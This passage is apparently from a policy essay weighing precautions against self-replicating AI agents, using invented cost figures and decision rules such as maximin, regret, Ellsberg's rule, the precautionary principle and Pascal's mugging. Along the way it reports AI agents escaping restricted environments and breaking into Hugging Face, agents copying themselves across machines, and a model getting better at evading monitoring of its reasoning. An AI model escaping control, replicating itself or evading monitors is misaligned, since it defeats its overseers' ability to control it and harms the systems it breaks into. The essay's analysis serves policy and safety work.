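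There is a reasonable case for waiting, but it depends on how quickly evidence is arriving. Anyone can soon check Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A government that acts today might also target the wrong kind of agent. If AI worms turn out to be the main danger, expensive customer checks at hosting providers will have achieved little. Defences may get cheaper too, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

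However, waiting has a cost, and it helps only if someone is producing evidence and someone else will act on it. In the invented example, a government that postpones the monitoring for a year without running a test loses $13 million on average and learns nothing. Without government effort, most new evidence will be about what new models can do, because AI companies and security researchers already publish that. Evidence about whether monitoring works, or how long agents can keep running on rented servers, is less likely to appear unless someone pays for it.

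### Waiting for a trigger

A trigger policy states in advance what evidence will lead to what action. Suppose the government keeps the invented monitoring service ready for $5 million a year and switches it on only when a warning sign appears. If the sign comes early enough in 60% of outbreaks, standby removes 18% of the expected loss and has a break-even probability of 0.14% a year. Running the service all the time would cost another $45 million a year and remove another 12% of the expected loss, which is worth the money only if the probability is above 1.9%. Standby is the best choice when the probability is between 0.14% and 1.9%, a range that includes the government's average estimate of 1.05%.

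If the sign came early enough in only 10% of outbreaks, standby would never be the best choice, because the government would get a tenth of the protection for a tenth of the price. False alarms would also count against it, since each one would start the full service.

### How replication stopped being a trigger at two AI companies

Leading AI companies have had policies of this kind since 2023. These policies list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. OpenAI and Anthropic both once included autonomous replication but have since stopped using it as a trigger for safeguards.

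OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored models on several risks, including "model autonomy". OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split model autonomy into parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures before release and which requires safeguards above a threshold. Autonomous replication became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies but doesn't use to hold back a model. OpenAI explained that its *threat model* for replication, the account of how the capability would lead to severe harm, was not mature enough.

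That was a fair description in April 2025, when RepliBench had just appeared and nobody had shown an agent breaking into a machine and copying itself there. The experiments of 2026 make it less persuasive. But OpenAI's other criteria might still keep replication off the list. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outbreak as costly as NotPetya, which did $10 billion in damage, would fall far short.

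The replication category also excludes agents that rely on capabilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking, so an AI worm would come under cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach the "High" cybersecurity threshold is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which a worm that spreads through badly protected machines may never need to do.

If a model develops the ability to replicate itself, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category. The company would then still have to decide on thresholds and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed, particularly for autonomous replication. He has a point, although a company can't write a precise trigger for a danger it can't describe. It could still test every major model for replication and publish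 the results, which requires much less certainty about how an outbreak would unfold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold so that it would have one while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of capability it first had in mind needed ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that the rewritten policy of February 2026 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research.

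Anthropic sensibly dropped a threshold that was too low, but did not replace it with a higher one. After the 2024 change, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the policy contained almost nothing about replication and nothing about models copying themselves out of the company. The old threshold had also been unclear. A comment on the post describes an Anthropic test of autonomy with five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the warning line at 50% overall. The commenter concluded that this line referred only to those five tasks, not to the tasks that defined the replication threshold.

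Anthropic has also become less willing to make binding commitments in general. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. The argument is somewhat persuasive for replication, because an agent can run on whichever company's model is easiest to obtain. But a promise to test and report puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than a promise to pause, so the argument doesn't explain why replication needs no threshold.

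OpenAI could still return replication to its list. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. But in November, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI still assessed its new model GPT-6.2 Astra for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

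### Can a trigger fire in time?

Inside an AI company, a trigger can be fast enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Software checks the models' activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor, so this precaution isn't especially cheap.

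When OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In the real incident, that would have been more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 the system flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If a replicator takes days to double in number, detection this fast leaves plenty of time to respond. The simulation is weaker evidence than the real detection, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the incident it simulated. The system may also become less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

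An outbreak that starts on rented servers or household devices is harder to detect and stop, because no one company can see all the copies or order a pause. Even if someone reported it, a government that first had to make a rule would act far too late. The US proposal for customer checks was still a proposal two years after the Commerce Department published it, and an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. A trigger for this kind of outbreak is useful only if officials and companies already have the authority, staff and plan to act on it.

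A trigger based on what new models can do gives earlier warning, but a model's ability can rise sharply between tests. In Palisade's experiment, Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two models released three months apart. A company that tested twice a year and planned to act at 50% could find its models well below that threshold in one test and far above it in the next. The threshold therefore has to be well below the dangerous level.

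OpenAI left itself this kind of margin for hacking capabilities. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and by 18 August it had paused much of the work on the model until that work met stricter security rules. It did not confirm that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A written threshold can therefore make a company take disruptive precautions before it has proof, although the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI another reason to be careful.

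OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This avoids having to guess the right threshold, because the model can't move to the next stage until the review is complete. But it guards only against agents that escape from OpenAI or misuse its models.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes common thresholds for all AI developers, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements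 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would be a poor trigger for precautions against replication for the same reason. Guan and colleagues made a small model into an effective worm by building better software around it, which would not have changed the model's perplexity.

Tests on the best closed models could give more useful warning, because open-weight models seem to reach similar abilities less than a year later. That leaves enough time to rehearse an emergency plan or switch on monitoring that hosting providers have already built, but not to replace the insecure devices in people's homes, so rules for new devices have to start before any trigger.

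## How should one choose when no probability can be defended?

Someone who can't defend any single probability can still choose sensibly, but the best choice depends on the decision rule. Rules that use the little people know about the probabilities tend to favour a cheap precaution against replicating agents, while rules based only on how bad the outcome could be tend to favour much more expensive precautions, or sometimes none.

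### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A casino faces risk, because it can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel. Researchers now often call the kind that can't be measured *deep uncertainty*, meaning that no one can defend a single probability for the outcomes.

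Knight thought numerical probabilities didn't apply when a decision-maker had no statistics on similar events, couldn't calculate the odds, or faced a unique event. An outbreak of replicating agents meets all three conditions.

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that people's choices imply probabilities anyway. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, argued in 1926 that believing something with a probability of one-third would lead someone to bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out rules for consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if they had definite probabilities. Richard Posner uses the same idea when he infers a probability from what a government spends on prevention.

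The Bayesians are right that nobody can avoid choosing, since a hosting provider that postpones a decision about monitoring has chosen to go without it for now. But their reply doesn't help the provider choose, because a provider that can't decide whether the probability is 0.1% or 5% can't infer it from a choice it hasn't made yet.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, challenged the claim that sensible choices always imply probabilities. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the player can choose among these bets:

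| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer A to B and D to C, but no set of probabilities fits both preferences. Choosing A over B implies that red is more likely than black, while choosing D (black or yellow) over C (red or yellow) implies that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins both bets. The players seem to want bets with known odds. A wins one time in three and D two times in three, but the chance of winning could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds for B and from one-third to certainty for C.

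Ellsberg mostly asked people informally, so his own evidence was weak, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supports it. Many people, including Savage himself, stood by their choices even after Ellsberg showed them that those choices broke Savage's rules.

A defender of those rules would say that these people are counting the bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person answering that they would trust their best estimate if they were betting pennies, but that with a lot at stake they also want to know how much they could lose if the estimate is wrong. He claims only that the arguments against this answer aren't conclusive.

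### Three options and four rules

Suppose a government can do nothing, pay for the $50 million monitoring service, or impose a strict measure that costs $3 billion a year. The monitoring service prevents 30% of the damage from an outbreak and the strict measure prevents 90%. A moderate outbreak does $1 billion of damage and a severe one $20 billion. All these figures are invented.

| Invented losses, $ millions | No outbreak | Moderate outbreak | Severe outbreak |
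|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Cheap measure | 50 | 750 | 14,050 |
| Strict measure | 3,000 | 3,100 | 5,000 |

One rule, called *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome under the strict measure is a loss of $5 billion, compared with $20 billion and $14.05 billion under the other two options, so maximin selects the strict measure. The choice would be the same if the chance of a severe outbreak were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

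In 1951 Savage proposed minimising *regret* instead. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have produced in the same circumstances. In a severe outbreak, for example, the strict measure would have produced the smallest loss, $5 billion, so the regret of choosing the cheap one would be $9.05 billion.

| Invented regrets, $ millions | No outbreak | Moderate outbreak | Severe outbreak | Greatest regret |
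|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 250 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Cheap measure | 50 | 0 | 9,050 | 9,050 |
| Strict measure | 3,000 | 2,350 | 0 | 3,000 |

Minimising the greatest regret also favours the strict measure. If the strict measure were unavailable, both rules would favour the cheap one over doing nothing.

These rules suit someone who knows nothing about how likely the outcomes are. Ellsberg thinks such ignorance is rare or nonexistent, and people know something about replicating agents. Nobody has documented an outbreak, for instance, so a 99% chance of a severe one next year would be hard to defend.

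At the other extreme, the expected-loss rule requires a definite probability for every outcome. With a 2% chance of a moderate outbreak and a 1% chance of a severe one, the cheap measure has the lowest expected loss at $204 million, but this is only $16 million less than the $220 million for doing nothing. The strict measure has an expected loss of about $3,022 million.

A fourth rule uses a range of probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised it in 1989 under the name *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected loss at every probability they take seriously, and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. Suppose the chance of a moderate outbreak stays at 2%, but the chance of a severe one could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%:

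| Invented expected losses, $ millions | Severe: 0.1% | Severe: 1% | Severe: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 220 | 1,020 |
| Cheap measure | 78 | 204 | 764 |
| Strict measure | 3,004 | 3,022 | 3,102 |

All three options have their highest expected loss at a probability of 5%, where the cheap measure's loss is the lowest, at $764 million. If the true probability were 0.1%, doing nothing would have been better by $38 million. A government that uses this rule accepts that possible waste in exchange for protection if the probability is higher.

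The result depends on the top of the range. If the highest credible chance of a severe outbreak were below about 0.7%, the same rule would favour doing nothing, and if it were above about 25%, the rule would favour the strict measure. So someone who takes the worried observer's earlier estimate of 33% seriously, and thinks the outbreak would be severe, should choose the strict measure. People who couldn't agree on a probability may not agree on a range either, although they are more likely to agree that 25% is too high than to agree on one number.

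Ellsberg's own rule scores each option by a weighted average of its result at the best estimate of the probability and its result at the worst reasonable estimate. The best estimate gets more weight when the decision-maker has more confidence in it. Suppose a sceptic's best estimate for a severe outbreak is 0.1%, but the sceptic can't rule out 5%. Cheap monitoring is then the better choice unless the best estimate gets more than 87% of the weight. The sceptic could therefore have a reason to pay for monitoring even while thinking it is probably a waste of money.

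### When the precaution itself may fail

In the loss table, each measure is assumed to reduce the damage from every outbreak. A measure might instead stop some outbreaks and have no effect on others. The worst outcome would then be an outbreak that the measure failed to stop, with a loss of $20 billion for doing nothing, $20.05 billion with the cheap measure and $23 billion with the strict one. Under maximin, the best choice would be to do nothing, because the worst loss would not include the cost of a failed precaution.

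The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm iron acetate would do to animals that drink the water at −5, so the worst outcome is −17 with iron acetate and −12 without it. Maximin therefore favours leaving the lake alone. Minimising regret favours adding iron acetate, because the greatest regret is 5 if it is added needlessly and 7 if it is withheld from a lake it could have saved.

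Hansson concludes that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice. That seems a poor result for a rule about precaution, because the rule then favors doing nothing over almost any costly safeguard if there is one case where the safeguard can't help. With replicating agents there will nearly always be such a case, for example an agent that rents its servers from a provider that does no monitoring.

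The range-of-probabilities rule has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the cheap measure's effectiveness is also uncertain and could be as low as 3%. With a 5% chance of a severe outbreak, the expected loss with the measure would be $1,039 million, compared with $1,020 million for doing nothing. A decision-maker who assumes the worst about both the danger and the precaution would not buy it. Even at a 5% chance of an outbreak, the measure has to remove at least 4.9% of the expected loss to be worth its cost.

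Ellsberg noticed that his rule often favours whatever people are already doing. People readily see the uncertainties of a new policy but tend to feel confident about a familiar one, sometimes because they have ignored its dangers. A company has this bias if it demands proof that monitoring works but doesn't ask for evidence that going without it is safe.

Minimising regret is more favourable to measures that might not work. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Clarke showed in 1993 that this rule can justify uncertain precautions if going without them would do enough damage. They also favour "dual purpose" policies, which bring other benefits even if they fail at their main aim. In the invented example, if the monitoring also prevented $20 million a year in ordinary fraud, the expected loss with monitoring in the pessimistic case would fall to $1,019 million, just below that of doing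 nothing.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with deep uncertainty through a *precautionary principle*, meaning roughly "better safe than sorry". It developed from a principle of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that versions of it had since appeared in at least 14 international documents.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without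 full scientific proof of cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak form of the precautionary principle trivial because everyone already follows it. OpenAI's treatment of replication suggests that not everyone does. In 2025 the company stopped using replication as a trigger for safeguards, saying that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm wasn't mature enough. Under the weak principle, that reason alone wouldn't justify postponing a cost-effective safeguard. But the principle includes no test for whether a safeguard is cost-effective, and a company can't judge that without some idea of how likely the harm is and how well the safeguard works.

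Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. It prohibits creating risks to health or the environment, but regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk of that kind. Suppose a government ordered hosting providers to shut down every agent whose owner they couldn't identify. That would reduce the risk of an outbreak, but it might also shut down agents that hospitals rely on or that find and fix security flaws. Read strictly, the principle would both require and prohibit the order.

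He argues that the principle seems useful only because people ignore some of the risks. They concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how likely those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. This warning is fair for replicating agents, because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic were memorable, while few people would hear about the thousands of innocent customers that a bad detector would cut off.

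Defenders of the precautionary principle accuse Sunstein of attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The first point doesn't apply to the Wingspread wording, which sets no minimum severity for the threatened harm. The second is stronger, since the side effects of a $50 million monitoring service would probably do much less harm than a $20 billion outbreak. But making that comparison means weighing harms against each other, which is what Sunstein says people should do instead of relying on the principle.

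*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form of the principle because its burden of proof requires companies to research the risks they create. For replicating agents, this might mean that a developer must show that an open-weight model can't copy itself before releasing the weights. The tests are cheap, but a model that fails to replicate in them may succeed with better software around it, so the developer could never fully prove its case. A strict burden of proof would therefore amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models. A looser one that required only a competent test and a published result would be another cheap precaution.

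The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He argued that any serious version of the principle, used as a decision rule, conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Randall replied that Peterson had assumed people can list every outcome and at least rank the outcomes by likelihood, whereas the principle is for cases in which they can't. That reply is harder to maintain now that Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) has extended Peterson's results to deep uncertainty and to outcomes that have no common measure of value. Supporters of the principle can still reject one of the conditions, but they have to say which one and why.

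### Worst-case reasoning for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower principle, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, where probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes.

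*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate principle for irreversible harm. Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should pay for an option to prevent it later. A monitoring service on standby is one such option.

Trying to eliminate the worst case can be a mistake even under deep uncertainty. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application, serious problems arise if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits, or create new uncertain risks. A strict control on all AI agents could do all three. A response plan that a hosting provider prepares and holds until it is needed causes almost none of this harm.

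The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when worst-case reasoning is appropriate. His 2006 version, which draws on conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin, has four requirements:

- Decision-makers don't know the probabilities, or have very little confidence in them.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
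- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) had already applied the first three conditions to climate change and thought one could reasonably argue that it met them. On the second, he cited a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost 2% of world output. He also quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that a permanent 2% loss would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062.

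Replicating agents clearly meet the first condition now. The second is also easy to meet by Gardiner's standard. Even the hypothetical strict measure would cost 0.015% of the output of a $20 trillion economy, and the monitoring service would cost far less.

The third condition is the difficult one. A $20 billion loss, or 0.1% of that economy, would be painful but not unacceptable for the country as a whole. It could be unacceptable for a $25 billion company that had to bear all of it. For a country, the plausible unacceptable outcomes are an outbreak that nobody can end and an AI takeover, but these have the least evidence behind them, so they are the most likely to fail the fourth condition.

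People disagree about how much evidence makes a threat realistic. David Resnik, another philosopher, distinguishes plausibility from probability. He thinks scientific arguments can make a threat plausible enough to take seriously even if people consider it almost impossible. A lasting outbreak probably meets that standard, because agents in experiments have broken into machines, copied themselves and continued for several generations. A takeover by replicating agents is harder to support, because it would also require abilities that none of these experiments tested.

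Gardiner's conditions therefore don't justify worst-case reasoning for an outbreak on the scale of NotPetya, but they might justify it for a permanent one. Even then, the reasoning supports only measures that would work against a permanent outbreak, and monitoring by hosting providers might not work.

Critics also doubt that any single set of conditions can define precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. On climate change, Gardiner wanted governments to start with changes that would pay for themselves and to adopt low-cost measures as soon as possible, though he admitted that it was hard to say how much more they should do. People can support those first steps without accepting worst-case reasoning.

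*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on bad outcomes. They are *ambiguity-aversion*, deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable, and *risk-avoidance*, giving extra weight to worse outcomes. If researchers established that a severe outbreak had exactly a 0.5% chance each year, someone averse only to ambiguity would have no further reason for special caution, but someone who gives extra weight to worse outcomes still would.

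### Looking for a measure that holds up in many futures

*Robust decision making* starts with the available options and looks for the conditions under which each would be a mistake. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in a 2003 book for RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. An analyst uses a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, finds those in which it performs badly, changes the policy to deal with them, and tests it again. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in most of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

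The next table shows a very small version of this analysis, using the invented options. It varies the chance of a severe outbreak and the effectiveness of the cheap measure. Each entry is an option's regret, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best option in that future.

| Chance of a severe outbreak | Loss removed by the cheap measure | Regret of doing nothing, $ millions | Regret of the cheap measure, $ millions | Regret of the strict measure, $ millions |
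|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0 | 49 | 2,964 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0 | 38 | 2,964 |
| 1% | 3% | 0 | 43 | 2,802 |
| 1% | 30% | 16 | 0 | 2,818 |
| 5% | 3% | 0 | 19 | 2,082 |
| 5% | 30% | 256 | 0 | 2,338 |
| 30% | 3% | 2,418 | 2,287 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 2,418 | 662 | 0 |

The cheap measure is best in only two of the eight futures, and doing nothing is best in four. But in the first six futures, the cheap measure is never more than $49 million worse than the best option, while doing nothing can be $256 million worse. The strict measure does badly in all six.

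The cheap measure fails in the last two rows. If a severe outbreak had a 30% chance, the government would need the strict measure. An analyst would therefore try combining the two, with the government paying for monitoring now and preparing the strict measure in case the danger turns out to be that high. If the preparation cost $10 million a year and officials recognised the danger in time, the greatest regret would fall from about $2.3 billion to about $60 million. If they didn't recognise it in time, the money spent on preparation would be wasted.

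The method still requires someone to judge which futures to include, and a government that leaves out the 30% rows will see no reason to prepare the strict measure. Doing nothing is best in half the rows, but that doesn't mean it is best half the time, because the futures needn't be equally likely.

### Why a low price makes the choice of rule matter less

The rules differ most in how much a measure may cost. The next table gives the highest yearly price at which each rule favours each of the two invented measures. It compares the cheap measure only with doing nothing, and the strict measure with both other options at their original prices. These prices hold if each measure reduces the damage from every outbreak by its stated percentage.

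| Rule | Highest price for the cheap measure | Highest price for the strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst loss | $6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Minimise the greatest regret | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Minimise expected loss, with a 1% chance of a severe outbreak | $66 million | $182 million |
| Minimise the highest expected loss, with a 0.1–5% chance | $306 million | $662 million |

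The monitoring costs $50 million, which is within every limit in its column, so all four rules favour it over doing nothing. The strict measure costs $3 billion and passes only under the first two rules, which ignore probability. People who disagree about which rule to use can therefore still agree to buy the monitoring, but they would have to settle that disagreement before deciding on the strict measure.

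The rules recommend different choices if the monitoring might achieve almost nothing. The worst-loss rule favours doing nothing if the monitoring might fail completely against a severe outbreak, and the range rule favours doing nothing if it might remove less than 4.9% of the loss. Minimising regret still favours the monitoring, because buying a useless service would waste $50 million, while going without one that works could cost hundreds of millions or more.

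## When does the case for cheap precautions fail?

A cheap precaution against self-replicating AI agents can still be a poor use of money if its side effects cancel the benefit, or if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. The case for it is also weak if it depends on assuming an almost unimaginable loss.

### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule multiplies probability by harm, so anyone can make a precaution look worthwhile by imagining a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term in 2007 for a story about a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays.

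In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward in return. Pascal thinks that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he puts no upper limit on how good things can get. If he sees one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, and the mugger promises 10 quadrillion happy days, handing over the wallet gains him an expected 10 days. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more days.

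*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a less far-fetched version of the problem. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future, which everyday actions have a tiny but realistic chance of affecting.

The case for precautions against replicating agents can go wrong in the same way. In the invented monitoring example, adding a one-in-100,000 chance that an outbreak kills everyone in the United States lowers the break-even probability from 0.83% to 0.31% a year. A one-in-10,000 chance lowers it to 0.05%. The choice between these two chances changes the break-even probability sixfold, and nobody has evidence favouring either one.

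EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on low-probability risks is not fundamentally different from voting, which people don't consider a mugging even though one vote almost never decides an election. This is a good defence of acting on small probabilities, but not of acting on made-up ones. Past elections give some idea of how often a single vote matters, and nothing comparable exists for extinction by replicating agents.

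A strict rule might also, with some tiny probability, shut down an agent that would have prevented an even worse disaster. Anyone who counts the tiny probability that the rule prevents a disaster has to count this one too, and without evidence for either, there is little reason to think that the balance favours the precaution.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found a difficulty similar to Pascal's mugging in the economics of climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) sets out his *dismal theorem*, which concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse.

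As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that causes $1 billion in damage, and that outbreaks ten times as large are rarer. The table shows how much each size of outbreak adds to the expected loss.

| Invented size of outbreak | If each is 1/20 as likely as the size before | If each is 1/5 as likely as the size before |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
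| $10 billion | $5 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 million | $80 million |

The middle column would never add up to more than $20 million, however many rows the table had. The right-hand column's total has no limit, and almost all of it comes from the largest disasters, which nobody has seen. Statisticians say that a distribution like this has a *fat tail*.

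Money losses do have a limit, since a country can't lose more than it has. Weitzman's theorem is about welfare, which has no such limit under common utility functions. With utility equal to −1/c, an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable as consumption c approaches zero. Weitzman asked how much people should give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is proportional to the average of

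c^(−η)

over all possible futures, where c is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures risk aversion (it is 2 for the −1/c curve). Analysts have to estimate from limited data how widely c might vary. Their uncertainty about the spread fattens the tail, so the probability of a terrible future can fall more slowly than c^(−η) rises. The average is then infinite, and people should apparently sacrifice any amount. Weitzman avoided a literal infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption that depends on how highly people value survival, but the answer still grows without limit as that value rises.

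William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which restrict both the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. In a draft of his 2011 article, Nordhaus (2010) accepted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't be applied when those conditions hold. But if the tail is thin enough, or if even extinction counts as a finite loss, the infinity disappears. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

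Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't require unlimited spending. But Weitzman's basic idea still holds, because a rare and poorly understood disaster can account for most of the average loss even when that average is finite.

### The case without an extreme loss

A supporter of cheap precautions can avoid both problems by ignoring any loss larger than the worst on record. If an outbreak would do $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did, the hypothetical monitoring breaks even at a probability of 1.7% a year. That is much higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and homeowners buy fire insurance even though well under 1% of homes catch fire in a typical year.

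But some supporters do depend on the extreme case. The decision-maker with an average loss of $28.6 billion got most of that figure from a 5% chance of a $500 billion outbreak that nobody can end. Capping the largest loss at $10 billion reduces the average to about $4.1 billion and raises the break-even probability from 0.58% to 4.1%. If this person thinks an outbreak has a 1% chance each year, the monitoring is worth buying only because of the possible permanent outbreak, so they have to defend the 5% estimate.

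### A thousand cheap precautions

Someone could make the same argument about a thousand other threats. At $50 million a year each, precautions against all of them would cost $50 billion a year.

That total isn't an objection in itself. If every measure averted $60 million of expected harm, the thousand together would leave society $10 billion better off. The difficulty is that governments have limited money and staff, so a measure has to compete with the alternatives as well as beat its own break-even probability. Suppose that a government has $100 million to spend on these measures:

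| Invented measure | Cost | Expected harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic warning system | $60 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| Flood warnings | $39 million | $90 million | $51 million |
| Rehearsals for an outbreak of agents | $1 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| Monitoring for replicating agents | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |

The best plan is to buy everything except the monitoring, for a total net benefit of $148 million. The monitoring would be worth its cost if judged alone, but adding it would mean giving up the pandemic system, and the total would fall to $68 million.

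Errors in the estimates cause a further problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose each of a thousand measures costs $50 million and averts $40 million in losses. Analysts mistakenly estimate the benefit at $80 million for half of the measures and $20 million for the rest. The government buys the 500 measures that appear to be worth more than they cost. It expects to gain $15 billion a year but loses $5 billion, because it bought only measures whose benefits the analysts had overestimated.

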